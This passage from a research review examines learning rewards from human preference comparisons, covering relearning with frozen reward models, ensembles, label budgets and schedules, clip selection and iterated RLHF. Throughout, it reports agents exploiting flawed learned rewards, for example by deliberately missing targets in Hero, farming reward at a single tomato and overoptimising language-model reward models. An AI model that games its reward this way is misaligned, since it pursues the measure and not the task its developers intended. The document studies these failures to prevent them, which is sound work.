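They first used Half-Cheetah, whose true reward is simple: forward speed minus a penalty for large movements. Every run used 2,000 comparisons of 50-step clips, spread evenly over 50 rounds. They varied only how long the original agent trained between rounds of labeling, from 20,000 to 160,000 steps per round, or 1 million to 8 million steps in total. For each training length, they learned ten reward models and trained five new agents on each, for a total of 50 new agents per training length.

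A larger budget produced a better original agent, but the new agents got worse as the budget grew. Someone choosing a reward model by the score of the agent trained alongside it would have picked the wrong one.

The labeled clips may explain this result. With 8 million steps, most of them showed high-scoring running, presumably because the agent became skilled within the first few rounds. With 1 million steps, the clips covered the range from poor to good much more evenly. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the large-budget reward models overfitted to skilled behaviour and gave poor guidance to an untrained agent. The Pong model had the opposite gap, since its labels covered clumsy play but not skilled play.

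McKinney and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, and a second experiment did not reproduce the pattern. In a 10-by-10 grid with a reward in one corner, training the original agent for longer did not noticeably lower new agents' scores, even though a measure of the distance between the learned and true rewards got worse after 400,000 steps. The researchers suggest that partial failure is unlikely in such a small task because the original agent either finds the best policy under the learned reward in every round or explores too little, in which case reward learning fails altogether.

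Someone who wants a reusable reward model should still be wary of training the agent for long stretches between batches of labels. Extra labels on early clips might help, because those clips show the kind of behaviour the next agent will start with, but the study did not test this.

### Averaging several reward models

McKinney and colleagues tested a change to the reward model in the two-room world, where the true reward is for staying in the inner room. The world is a 20-by-20 grid with a two-cell gap in the wall between the rooms. True rewards range from −1 to +10. Each reward model learned from 2,500 comparisons of 30-step clips, and they repeated the experiment 20 times. They computed each new agent's policy directly from the learned reward, so luck in exploration did not affect the relearning.

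With a single reward network, some new agents did much better than the original ones, but almost as many did much worse and scored close to zero. When McKinney and colleagues averaged the outputs of five networks, every new agent did at least as well as its original. The original agents did about equally well with one network or five, so the benefit appeared only in the relearning test.

Averaging helps because the networks make different mistakes in places that the labels don't cover. If each of the five networks gave a value of 15 to a different cell in the outer room and 0 to the rest of that room, an agent trained on any one of them would leave the inner room, where the highest value is 10, to reach that cell. In the average, each of those five cells has a value of only 3, so the agent stays in the inner room. More generally, averaging five independent errors of equal size reduces their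 typical size by a factor of √5, or about 2.2.

Averaging an ensemble's outputs does not reduce errors that all its networks share. Every network learns from samples of the same labels. If those labels never distinguish a near miss from a hit, all five networks may reward near misses, and so will their average. Ibarz and colleagues used a single network, so their results don't show whether an ensemble would have prevented the failures in Hero and the other two games.

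Sapora and colleagues combined an ensemble of five reward networks with two other changes. They trained the networks on all of the agents' past trajectories so that the networks would not forget what they had learned earlier. They also reset the policies to random behaviour from time to time, less often as training went on, so the networks received data from unskilled policies even late in the run. New agents trained on the resulting rewards did significantly better, although learning in Walker and Ant was slow.

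The resets look especially promising for preference learning. Keeping every label from the whole run is not enough, since Ibarz and colleagues did so and their models still failed. A restarted agent would produce new clips of clumsy play under the latest reward model. Some might show failed reaches for the key, which a labeler could compare with successful ones.

### Later attempts at reuse

In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) ran a relearning test on a different kind of reward model, one that learns only a correction to a reward function written by a person. In each round, the labeler compares the behaviour of an agent optimised for the current reward with that of a reference policy. The researchers then froze the corrected reward and used it to train new agents with different random seeds on simulated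 traffic control, pandemic policy and glucose monitoring.

The new agents came close to the best possible performance in all three tasks. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill also continued training them for longer than the original agents had been trained. The extra steps improved the result in the pandemic task, but performance got worse in the glucose monitoring task when training went on for substantially longer. The researchers advise training a new agent for the same number of steps as during the repair. That limit is sensible when the algorithm stays the same, but a more capable agent might find the same fault in fewer steps.

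A robotics experiment similarly shows that a frozen reward model can be good enough for a short training run but harmful in a longer one. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) trained a policy in LIBERO, a simulated set of robot tasks, with rewards from a learned model that classified each attempt as a success or failure. The model correctly identified most successes but also counted many failures as successes. After about 300 updates, the true success rate stopped improving and eventually declined, while the model's estimate of it levelled off at a high value. A second run with the same model stopped after 200 updates, before the decline began in the first run.

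Failed attempts in the training data may make reuse safer. *Robometer* (2026) describes a robot reward model trained on comparisons of whole trajectories, including failures. On two tasks from a set the model had not seen, new policies trained with it needed a quarter to half as much experience as policies rewarded only for success. They also learned more efficiently than policies trained with versions of the model that lacked failure data. The frozen Atari models probably lacked examples of failure, since the original agents had stopped producing near misses.

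Reuse can also fail when the new agent differs from the one that supplied the training data. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trained language-model judges on answers from three sources: a Llama 3 model, a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters, and the smaller Qwen3 model that the judges were meant to improve. All the judges got better at assessing held-out answers from their own source, but the two trained on other models' answers did not improve results on the downstream task. A good validation score on one agent's behaviour is weak evidence that a reward model will work for another agent.

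### Whether a reward model has to survive reuse

McKinney and colleagues argue from relearning failures that a method has not learned a reward function if developers can use only the original agent and must discard the reward model. At most, it has learned a policy from preferences, with the reward model as a training aid. A reward function that captured the task should also be able to train an agent with a different design or a stronger learning algorithm.

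Leike and colleagues argued that separating the reward model from the policy lets developers check what the agent is optimising for, tell whether a fault lies in the policy or the reward, and later keep the reward model while replacing the agent with a more capable one. Developers cannot safely make that replacement if the reward model fails a relearning test.

*Defining and characterizing reward gaming* (2022) suggests a more modest role for learned rewards, as aids to policy learning. In that role, the loophole in Hero matters little as long as labels keep correcting it and the final agent plays well. Ackermann and colleagues' argument that the best-fitting reward model changes with the policy lends support to this view. In their tests on summarisation and chatbots, periodically refitting the reward model as the policy was updated was enough to improve results significantly. David Krueger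 co-wrote the 2022 paper as well as the papers by Leike and colleagues and McKinney and colleagues, so the two views do not come from rival camps.

Some projects need the reward model itself. *DrS* (2024) sets out to learn rewards that can train agents on new tasks, and judges them mainly by training agents from scratch. As a compromise, it also tests fine-tuning the original policy on the new task with the learned reward. This worked slightly better than fine-tuning with a hand-designed reward. Starting from a competent policy means the reward model doesn't have to guide an untrained one.

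That difference affects how to interpret a failed relearning test. In Hero, the new agent collected ever more predicted reward by missing the spider, so the frozen model ranked the wrong behaviour above the right one. In Half-Cheetah, McKinney and colleagues favour the explanation that the reward model gives poor guidance to an untrained agent. A model with that fault might still rank a skilled runner above everything else. To distinguish the two cases, one can run the original policy for a few episodes and compute its predicted reward under the frozen model. If the failed new agent has the higher predicted reward, the model rewards the wrong behaviour. If the original agent does, the new agent has failed to find behaviour that the model rates more highly, and a better starting policy may be enough to fix that.

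A developer who wants only a policy still needs the reward model until training ends. If the labels run out while the agent is still learning, the rest of the run depends on a frozen model. A relearning test gives some warning of what that model will reward, and it requires another training run but no more human labels.

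## How many labels were needed, and when

Simulated robot tasks needed only a few hundred labels. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues trained agents on eight of these tasks with 350, 700 or 1,400 synthetic labels each. With 700, the agents nearly matched ones trained on the true reward, though their learning was less stable. With 1,400, they did slightly better than the true-reward agents. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reward model rewards any behaviour that usually leads to a reward, which makes the task easier to learn. The same tendency can do harm once the model is frozen, as the near misses in Hero showed.

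Atari took several thousand labels. Christiano and colleagues collected 5,500 human labels per game and compared them with synthetic budgets that included 3,300 and 5,500. (Their text on Atari gives 350, 700 and 1,400 synthetic labels, apparently copied by mistake from the robot tasks, since the same passage goes on to discuss results with 3,300.) In 2018 Ibarz and colleagues set those scores beside their own, from agents that also learned from synthetic labels alone but used a different learning algorithm:

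| Game | 2017, 3,300 labels | 2017, 5,500 labels | 2018, 3,400 labels | 2018, 6,800 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 10,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| Breakout | 20 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Enduro | 0 | 0 | 1,400 | 1,600 |
| Pong | 20 | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| Qbert | 5,000 | 13,000 | 7,800 | 5,800 |
| Seaquest | 800 | 1,200 | 800 | 1,000 |

In the 2017 setup, 2,200 extra labels more than doubled the Qbert score and raised the Seaquest score by half, but made no difference in the other four games. In 2018, twice as many labels more than doubled the Breakout score, while the scores in BeamRider and Qbert fell. Each score comes from about three runs, so the smaller differences may be noise. In Enduro and BeamRider, the choice of learning algorithm mattered far more than the number of labels.

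### Where more labels helped

Ibarz and colleagues also trained agents that began by imitating an expert's recorded games. They tested a full budget of 6,800 labels and smaller budgets of 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133.

Pong needed very few synthetic labels in any setup. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Qbert, scores rose with the number of labels when the agent also learned from expert demonstrations. Without demonstrations, agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye with any number of labels. An agent that never reaches a key or a suspect produces no clips worth comparing, so more comparisons don't help. In Qbert, agents scored higher with 1,133 labels and demonstrations than with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations.

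The recordings also took little human time to make. At 15 steps a second, they amount to 12 to 84 minutes of play per game, compared with about nine hours of labeling for the full budget. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that adding them typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score. Enduro was an exception. The expert played it worse than the trained agents did, and more labels raised the score only when the agent had no recordings to imitate.

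Seaquest shows another way extra labels can be wasted. The submarine has to surface for air, but the agent never learned to do this. The synthetic labeler penalized the end of a game, but the penalty was small, and an agent that stayed underwater could use the extra time to shoot more fish. The comparisons also didn't show how many more points the game gives for bringing a full load of divers to the surface than for shooting enemies. More labels of the same kind would have given the reward model the same information.

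### Human labels against synthetic ones

On most of the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues found that 700 human labels worked as well as somewhere between 350 and 700 synthetic ones. The exception was Ant, where human labels did better than synthetic ones. On most Atari games, human labels did as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and 5,500 human labels often did about as well as 3,300 synthetic ones, which is 40% fewer.

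These ratios are rough. Each human result in 2017 came from a single run, while each synthetic curve averaged three or five runs. One of the researchers labeled Reacher and Half-Cheetah because time was short, and one contractor on Hopper strayed from the labeling schedule, which made the agent's progress irregular.

Christiano and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the gap on Atari: mistakes, disagreements between contractors who labeled the same run, and uneven working hours. The last is a problem of timing. If a contractor answers several hundred questions in one sitting and then stops for a day, the labels cluster on whatever the agent was doing during that sitting. Scheduling contractors' hours more evenly could fix this without collecting more labels.

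In the 2018 experiments, human labels outperformed synthetic ones only in BeamRider. They did about as well in most other games and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, where the labelers' aims or mistakes had distorted the reward model. Pong needed hardly any synthetic labels, but its score improved significantly when the number of human labels rose from 3,400 to 6,800. Developers who use synthetic experiments to estimate how many human labels they need should therefore allow for more than the extra two-thirds implied by the 2017 figures, at least in tasks where people may reward something other than the score.

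### The declining schedule

Both Atari studies asked for labels at a falling rate. After T steps of training, the rate was roughly proportional to

$$\frac{5{,}000{,}000}{T + 5{,}000{,}000}$$

The rate is therefore half its initial value after 5 million steps, and one eleventh of it after 50 million. In the full 2018 schedule, 500 labels came before the main training and 6,300 during it. Adding up the rate over time gives the number collected by step T:

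$$N(T) = 500 + 6{,}300 \times \frac{\ln(1 + T/5{,}000{,}000)}{\ln 11}$$

Ibarz and colleagues assumed that a person labels 750 pairs an hour. The schedule then works out as follows:

| Stage of training | New labels (approx.) | Labels per 100,000 steps | Labeling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the main loop | 500 | – | 40 min |
| 0–10 million steps | 2,890 | 29 | 3 h 51 min |
| 10–20 million | 1,340 | 13 | 1 h 47 min |
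| 20–30 million | 880 | 9 | 1 h 11 min |
| 30–40 million | 660 | 7 | 53 min |
| 40–50 million | 530 | 5 | 42 min |

Half of the 6,300 labels arrive by about 11.6 million steps, less than a quarter of the way through training. Labeling all of them takes about nine hours, and they cover less than 1% of the agent's experience. With the smallest budget, about 90 labels arrive during the last 10 million steps, an average of less than one per round of 100,000 steps.

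In the robot tasks, a quarter of the labels came before training, and the labeling rate fell faster, halving after 2 million steps. Christiano and colleagues describe the schedule as a compromise between having a good reward model from the start and adapting it as the agent reaches new states.

Neither study tested the falling rate against a constant one. In 2021, Lee and colleagues did so for B-Pref, using synthetic labels and ten runs per schedule. They compared a constant rate, a falling rate that doubled the first batch, and a rising rate that halved it, all with the same total number of labels. In most tasks, neither the falling nor the rising rate did much better than the constant one. For simulated robots, the exact shape of the schedule seems to matter little as long as labels continue throughout training. Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison on Atari, where the agent's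 situation changes much more over a run.

A constant rate also favours early behaviour more than it seems to. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) works out why. Suppose the system adds trajectories to a pool one at a time and draws each pair at random from the whole pool. The early trajectories stay available for the entire run, while the late ones get only a few chances. If the pool ends with n trajectories, the expected number of labels for a pair whose later member arrived in position m is proportional to

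$$\frac{n}{m-1} - 1$$

With 100 trajectories, a pair completed by the 11th can expect nine times as many labels as a pair completed by the 51st. To even this out, labelling has to speed up as the pool grows. This bias toward early pairs affects methods that choose clips from all stored experience, as Lee and colleagues did. Ibarz and colleagues drew their clips from the latest round, so only the labelling schedule favoured early behaviour in their runs. Equal coverage isn't always the goal, since Hu and colleagues argue that labels on behaviour the current policy no longer produces waste the budget.

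The best schedule may also depend on who provides the labels. *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (2024) replaces the person with a language model that reads a text description of two trajectories. The system asks about each pair twice, in opposite orders, and discards the pair if the answers conflict. Even with this check, the language model had trouble telling the trajectories apart early in training and produced many wrong labels. A falling schedule would request most of its labels at that stage.

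### How long labels can wait

In the 2018 experiments, batches of human labels arrived six hours, or 12 rounds, apart, so the agent trained for up to 1.2 million steps with a reward model that had no labels on the agent's latest behaviour. In most games, the agent still scored about as well as with synthetic labels, so a delay of this length was tolerable.

At two rounds an hour, 500 rounds take more than ten days. If the labelers followed the schedule exactly and worked every six hours, they would label about 565 comparisons in the first session, which would take 45 minutes, and about 58 in the last, which would take less than five. Having someone available several times a day for ten days is therefore a bigger difficulty with online labeling than the nine hours of work.

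The experiment didn't isolate the effect of the delay, because the human and synthetic runs also had different labelers. A cleaner test would delay synthetic labels by 12 rounds, then 50, then 100. None of the later studies discussed here includes this test, though three come close.

The closest evidence on label timing comes from the Half-Cheetah experiment by McKinney and colleagues, in which longer training between batches of labels improved the original agent but made the reward model worse for reuse. The original agent also trained more in total, which may have hidden any harm from the longer gaps between batches.

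*Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (2023) varied how often people answered questions and how many they answered each time. Its labels steer exploration towards a goal rather than train a reward model on clips, so its numbers may not apply to reward models. When people were asked less often, the system needed fewer labels but more steps in the environment. In a maze of four rooms, five comparisons per session worked about as well as 20 or 100, but a single comparison worked much worse. If reward models behave similarly, short, frequent sessions would make better use of a small number of labels than long, rare ones.

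*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) gives a theoretical analysis of an algorithm that normally needs fresh preferences in every round. The algorithm has a "no-regret" guarantee, meaning that its average shortfall from the best fixed choice shrinks towards zero over time. It can also hold the policy still, collect a batch of B pairs and send them to people together. The guarantee still holds if B stays below the order of √T, where T is the number of rounds. √T is 100 for 10,000 rounds and 1,000 for a million, so longer runs can use larger batches, but each batch must be a smaller share of the run. The formula leaves out constant factors and can't be used to work out how many hours to wait between batches. The analysis also assumes that the policy pauses until the labels arrive, whereas the Atari agents carried on training.

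### What the labels cost

Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36, for roughly five hours of work at the US minimum wage. A day of computing for the same Atari run cost about $25. They concluded that cutting the number of labels further would already bring little benefit. At the same wage, the nine hours of labeling in the 2018 schedule would cost about $65.

These sums cover only the time that people without expertise spent answering. They leave out the cost of keeping labelers on call, which a frozen reward model saves. They are also based on answers that take a few seconds each. If a doctor had to compare two courses of treatment, the labels would soon cost far more than the computing, and a method that needed a tenth as many labels would save a great deal of money.

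### Smaller budgets since 2021

Much of the later work has tried to use fewer labels. In the PEBBLE experiments of 2021, Lee and colleagues trained agents to control three simulated robots, using 400, 700 or 1,400 synthetic labels. With 1,400, the agents matched ones trained by the same algorithm on the true reward. Lee and colleagues also tested a version of the 2017 method with a newer learning algorithm. Even with up to 2,100 labels, its agents did worse than ones trained by that algorithm on the true reward.

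Besides recomputing the rewards of stored experience, Lee and colleagues had the agent explore for 10,000 steps before the first label. During this period, the agent earned a reward for reaching states far from those it had already visited, so the first clips showed varied movement instead of aimless twitching. Adding this exploration to the 2017 method also improved its results on two of the three robots. The exploration addresses the weakness that caused the endless rallies in Pong.

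With people as labelers, the savings look even larger. Hopper learned a backflip from 50 comparisons, down from 900 in 2017. A four-legged robot learned to wave a front leg from 200 comparisons, and Walker learned to walk on both legs from another 200. An earlier agent trained on Walker's standard hand-written reward had got top scores while hopping on one leg. However, the researchers gave these labels themselves and judged the results by eye, and they may have been better than most people at picking out useful differences.

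Small label totals also mean that labeling ends early. On Walker, Lee and colleagues asked for labels every 20,000 steps in ten sessions, so even the 1,400 labels ran out after about 200,000 steps. Any training after that used a frozen reward model. A low label count can therefore mean a long frozen stretch, and readers can't tell how long it was if a paper reports only the total.

Robot arm tasks needed many more labels. PEBBLE used between 2,500 and 50,000 synthetic labels to learn tasks such as opening a drawer or pressing a button. At 750 an hour, 50,000 labels would take a person about 67 hours. The reward model has to learn more than a preference for speed, because the arm must reach, touch and move an object whose position changes between episodes.

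*Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) used as few as 50 labels for walking and running tasks, and from 2,500 to 20,000 for a button-pressing task. Its method trains the reward model to capture how the environment responds to actions as well as what the labeler prefers. This helped most when tasks were harder or when labels were few or noisy. *PB²* (2025) tested simple navigation tasks with 4 to 20 comparisons. Such small numbers suit tasks with a very simple reward and are little guide to how many labels a game like Montezuma's Revenge would need.

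### Correcting a written reward

All of these methods learn the reward from nothing. Often, though, a person can write down a reward that is mostly right. The 2025 reward repair method of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues adds a learned correction to it:

$$\hat{r} = r_{\text{written}} + g$$

Here g is a neural network that starts at zero. Its labels compare the current agent with a reference policy, such as one that imitates existing practice.

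A small example from the paper shows why this can save labels. An agent chooses one of n options. The written reward ranks option 1 first and option n second, but option n is actually the best and option 1 is poor. The reference policy always picks option 2, which is better than option 1. The first comparison, between options 1 and 2, reveals that option 1 is overrated. Once the correction lowers option 1, option n ranks first and the agent needs no more labels, however many options there are. A method that compared options at random would need more labels as n grows. The advantage depends on the written reward having few serious errors. If it ranked 100 bad options above the best one, the system might have to discover and lower each of them.

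The training loss encourages this kind of correction by adding two terms to the usual cross-entropy. The first keeps g near zero wherever the written reward already agrees with the label. The second keeps g near zero on the preferred trajectory when they disagree, so the system fixes the ranking by lowering the worse trajectory's reward rather than raising the better one's. Both terms weaken as labels accumulate, in case the written reward is wrong in some other way.

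Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on four tasks where the written reward leads agents astray:

| Task | Synthetic labels per round | Labels after two rounds | What the labeler compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watering tomatoes in a grid | 361 | 722 | Whole episodes of 100 steps |
| Traffic control | 361 | 722 | Whole episodes of 300 steps |
| Glucose monitoring | 1,521 | 3,042 | Thirds of an episode, 1,920 steps each |
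| Pandemic policy | 6,241 | 12,482 | Whole episodes of 192 steps |

After two rounds, the repaired reward produced better agents than every competing method in three of the tasks and matched the best competitor in traffic control. It also did well when the reference policy was random. But the pandemic task used more labels in two rounds than any of the Atari runs described above used in total, and a person would need far longer than a few seconds to compare two pandemic policies over 192 steps. The labels also overlap heavily, because the system compares each of 79 trajectories from one policy with each of 79 from the other, so 6,241 labels cover only 158 trajectories. A person could probably supply most of that information with far fewer judgments.

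The grid task also shows that more labels do not guarantee success. A reward model learned from scratch with 1,800 labels, collected throughout training, still gave reward for every visit to a tomato, although only the first visit waters it. The agent stood by a single tomato and collected the reward repeatedly. In several tasks, the competing methods alternately improved and worsened as labels accumulated, so a developer without access to the true reward could not tell when to stop.

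PEBBLE's label savings also did not carry over. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added its exploration phase to learning from scratch, the early results still fell short of reward repair except in traffic control. They suspect that exploring widely is a poor use of labels where most actions are bad, as with insulin doses, because comparing many harmful treatments reveals little about a good one.

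### The untested middle

These experiments give a fair idea of how many labels a task needs in total, but much less evidence of how many must be collected while the agent is training.

In the 2017 ablation, none of the labels were collected during training. In the standard 2017 runs, 75% were collected during training on the robots and 91% on Atari. Ibarz and colleagues varied the label budget sixfold but scaled the first batch with it, so about 93% of the labels came during training on every budget. With ten sessions on the walking tasks, PEBBLE collects about 90% of its labels after the first session. B-Pref's rising schedule would increase that to roughly 95%, and its falling schedule would reduce it to roughly 80%.

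Runs collected either none of their labels during training or at least 75% of them. A developer who can collect only a fifth during training therefore has no direct evidence on whether that is enough. A fifth might be enough if a few well-timed corrections close the worst loopholes, or it might only delay the failure. The answer probably differs by task, with Reacher needing fewer late labels than Pong.

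The effect of the online share of labels would be simple to measure with a synthetic labeler. One could fix the total at 3,300 labels, raise the online share from zero to 75% in steps, and record the predicted and true reward throughout each run. The final score alone would not be enough, because a run can end well even if the policy exploited the reward model for a long time, or end badly because the policy explored too little.

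## Choosing clips to label and refitting the model

The simplest way to choose clips for labelers to compare is to pick pairs at random. Christiano and colleagues tried to learn more from each label by choosing pairs their reward model was uncertain about.

### Random choice and disagreement

They trained three reward networks, each on its own random sample of the labels. The system considered about ten candidate pairs of clips for every pair it sent to a labeler. Each network predicted the probability that the labeler would prefer the first clip, and the system kept the pairs whose three predictions had the highest variance. For example, it would probably send a pair with predictions of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, which have a variance of 0.107, but skip a pair with three predictions of 0.9, which have a variance of zero.

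Choosing the clips on which the networks disagree most made results worse on some tasks in 2017, and in 2018 Ibarz and colleagues found that it did no better than random choice. Christiano and colleagues had called this rule a crude approximation and wrote that a system would ideally choose each query by the expected value of the information it brings. Disagreement shows that a label would change the reward model, but the change may not help the agent. For example, three networks may disagree most about a clip of a robot lying in an odd position that it will never be in again, and labeling that clip does not help the robot walk.

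Like averaging, the rule can't help with errors that all the networks share, because it asks only where they disagree.

### Labels on recent behaviour

In 2023 Hu and colleagues offered a more specific explanation, which they call query-policy misalignment. Methods such as PEBBLE pick clips from a store of past experience. Many of those clips show what earlier versions of the policy did, so labels on them correct the reward model for states the agent no longer visits.

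Hu and colleagues illustrated this with a point that has to cross a square from (1, 1) to (10, 10). The point can move up to one unit in each direction per step, so the shortest route takes nine steps. The true reward at each step is minus the distance to the goal. A synthetic labeler compared eight pairs of five-step clips, one pair per session. They ran PEBBLE with three ways of choosing the pairs: at random from the store, by disagreement, and from recently collected clips. The first pair was always random, but after that the random and disagreement rules mostly picked clips from outside the area that the current policy visited. The agent learned much better with recent clips, and its learned reward discouraged detours more strongly than the true reward did.

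Eight labels are too few to cover the whole square, so the choice of clips is unusually important in this example. Hu and colleagues therefore repeated the test on Walker and Half-Cheetah. At every labeling session they computed how likely the current policy was to take the actions in the chosen clips, and for PEBBLE's clips this likelihood was low. When they changed only the selection rule, the likelihood rose substantially and the agents scored significantly higher.

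Hu and colleagues made a small change, cutting PEBBLE's selection buffer from 100 trajectories to the latest 10 for most tasks. They picked clips from it at random and used one reward network instead of three. A buffer of 50 brought no improvement on a running task with a four-legged robot, probably because it still held behaviour the agent had abandoned. But clips from a very small buffer may be too alike for a comparison to provide much information.

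Performance declined when Hu and colleagues drew either 20% or 50% of the pairs from the whole store of experience and the rest from the recent buffer. Old experience may contain something good, but they argue that a search through it finds high-reward clips only by chance, and that a small number of labels is better used on what the agent is doing now.

They support this with an error bound. Let ε be the reward model's average error on the states and actions that the current policy visits, and let α be the average error in the agent's own estimate of how much predicted reward will follow. Then, on that same behaviour,

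$$\text{error in estimated true value} \le \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha$$

where γ is the discount, the factor by which the agent shrinks rewards for each step of delay. With γ = 0.99, an average error of 0.01 per step can add up to an error of 1 in the estimated total. The reward model's errors elsewhere do not enter the bound. However, it covers only the value of the agent's present behaviour. Exploitation starts when the agent discovers an overvalued action that it did not take before, and labels on recent behaviour can catch that only afterwards.

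The full method also draws half of the policy's training experience from the recent buffer, where the labels are, and cuts each labeled pair into 20 pairs of shorter clips to enlarge the reward model's training set. Hu and colleagues compared the full method with PEBBLE and with SURF, which adds guessed labels for unlabeled pairs. Each method had the same number of synthetic labels and five runs per task. The last two rows of the table give success rates, and the others give average scores.

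| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | SURF | Hu and colleagues | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 100 | 389 | 611 | 803 | 949 |
| Half-Cheetah, running | 100 | 521 | 462 | 653 | 812 |
| Four-legged robot, walking | 1,000 | 491 | 458 | 670 | 925 |
| Humanoid, standing | 5,000 | 28 | 45 | 79 | 503 |
| Humanoid, standing | 10,000 | 385 | 333 | 467 | 503 |
| Robot arm, opening a drawer | 3,000 | 58% | 47% | 65% | 92% |
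| Robot arm, opening a door | 3,000 | 80% | 50% | 84% | 100% |

The new method has the highest average of the three in every row, but results vary widely between runs. In the drawer task, it leads PEBBLE by 7 percentage points, while the standard deviations exceed 40. The gain on Walker is much more convincing. Better selection was not enough in the humanoid experiments, where every method failed with 5,000 labels. Adding the three changes one at a time showed that using recent clips helped by itself, but the full gain also required changing how the policy reuses experience.

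Hu and colleagues cite the disappointing 2018 results of choosing clips by disagreement as part of what they set out to explain. Their explanation does not fit those results well, because Ibarz and colleagues drew clips from the latest round. It also does not fit the 2017 experiments, which drew clips from fresh experience, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that misalignment does not arise in such methods. Disagreement must have failed on Atari for some other reason. A developer who already labels only the latest behaviour is unlikely to see the gains in the table.

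### Rescoring old experience

After a refit, an agent that reuses stored experience can learn from a mixture of old and new rewards. Suppose an early model gives +0.5 to a lunge that makes a robot fall, and the refitted model gives it −0.5. If half the stored lunges carry the old reward and half the new one, their rewards average 0, and the agent learns that lunging is harmless even though neither model gives it a reward of 0.

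Ibarz and colleagues kept rewards up to date by computing them with the current model each time the agent drew a stored step for training. PEBBLE does so by relabeling every stored step once after each refit. This takes less computation when the agent draws each step many times between refits, because Ibarz and colleagues' method runs the reward model again on every draw.

Rescoring does not update everything that the agent learned from the old rewards. Most of these algorithms also train a value function V, which estimates how much reward will follow from a state. They repeatedly move that estimate towards

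$$r + \gamma V(\text{next state})$$

A refit changes r immediately, but V needs many updates before it reflects the new rewards. Working with language models, Ackermann and colleagues reset the value function whenever they changed the reward model. Retraining the reward model every 100,000 training samples gave better results than retraining it every 50,000 or 25,000. They suspect that the value function was too inaccurate just after each reset to guide the policy well. Refitting as often as possible is therefore not always best, even when labels are plentiful.

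### Normalising a moving reward

The reward model's outputs can also shift between rounds even when the task hasn't changed. The predicted preference depends only on the difference between two clips' rewards, so two successive fits can predict the same preference for every pair and still give the agent rewards around 0 in one round and around 10 in the next. The agent's value function would then be wrong everywhere.

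Christiano and colleagues prevented this by rescaling the predicted rewards to a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation. They also normalised each of the three networks separately before averaging them. Otherwise, a network whose outputs were ten times as large as the others' would dominate the average. Output size is a concern with a synthetic labeler that never makes mistakes, because a network that already ranks every pair correctly can lower its loss further by scaling up all its rewards.

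Christiano and colleagues chose learning algorithms that use only fresh experience because earlier researchers had used such methods successfully when the reward kept changing. For the robots they used TRPO, which changes the policy only slightly at each update. With a fixed reward, those small steps usually preserve enough random variation for the agent to explore. If the reward changes after the policy has settled on one way of moving, the agent may rarely try the actions that the new reward model scores highly. They therefore adjusted TRPO's entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping the choice of actions random. They left every other setting at values known to work for ordinary reinforcement learning.

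Hu and colleagues give some evidence that exploration matters here. Their learning algorithm also rewards randomness, and agents did worse without that part. But they didn't run the same test with a fixed reward, so their result doesn't show that a moving reward needs more exploration than a fixed one.

### Keeping or discarding old labels

In 2017 Christiano and colleagues trained their Atari reward models on only the latest 3,000 labels, while in 2018 Ibarz and colleagues kept all of theirs. Under the declining schedule, by the end of a 2017 run with 5,500 labels over 50 million steps, the reward model's training data would no longer include any labels from the first 8 million steps.

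Discarding old labels gives new behaviour more weight. In the full 2018 schedule, about 530 of the 6,800 labels came from the last 10 million steps. That was 8% of the training data, and it would have been 18% in a window of the latest 3,000 labels. But a window also removes evidence about clumsy behaviour, which matters if the agent starts behaving that way again or if someone reuses the model to train a new agent. The two studies differed in too many other ways for their scores to show which approach is better.

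Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, made the comparison directly with language models. In each of four rounds, the current policy generated pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a simulated labeler chose the better answer in each pair. They then trained a new reward model and optimised a policy against it for 6,000 steps. The labeler was a reward model with 7 billion parameters. The policy had 410 million, and the trained reward models had 70 or 160 million. Most results come from eight runs with different random seeds.

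The experiment compared three ways of using the labels: only the latest round's, all rounds' pooled, or an equal share from each round, totaling 1,000 labels. Pooling worked best. Once the policy had moved far from its starting point, it severely exploited the first round's reward model, and the labeler's average score for the policy's answers fell below zero. By the fourth round, all three methods kept the score positive at similar distances.

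The pooled reward model had 4,000 comparisons by then and the others had 1,000, so the test varied both the age of the labels and their number. The equal-share version included old labels without increasing the total, and it did only slightly better than the model trained on the latest 1,000. Most of the advantage of pooling therefore seems to come from having more labels. That is still a good reason to keep the old labels, since the developer has already paid for them.

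Pooling old and new labels fits well with choosing clips from recent behaviour. Hu and colleagues picked every new pair from the latest trajectories but kept all the labels in the training set, so the reward model could learn from each stage of the run.

### Restarting the policy

Wolf and colleagues also compared restarting the policy each round from the base model, which had learned from example answers but had not yet trained on any reward, with continuing from the previous round's policy. Restarting was more robust. Policies that continued from the previous round exploited the reward model again in the second round and did not recover, and the labeler's average score for them stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Policies that restarted from the base model, with labels sampled the same way, improved every round.

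A better reward model may come too late for a policy that has already learned to exploit a worse one. Wolf and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the policy's loss of randomness. After prolonged training, the policy gives nearly all its probability to a few kinds of answer and has little chance of discovering others. Starting a round from a policy partway between the previous round's initial and final policies led to steady improvement, but it did not catch up with a full restart, and the worst runs did not recover.

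Restarting is practical for language models because the base model is already competent. An Atari agent that restarted after each of 500 rounds would have only 100,000 steps to learn the game each time. Occasional restarts might be feasible, but they would discard a lot of training.

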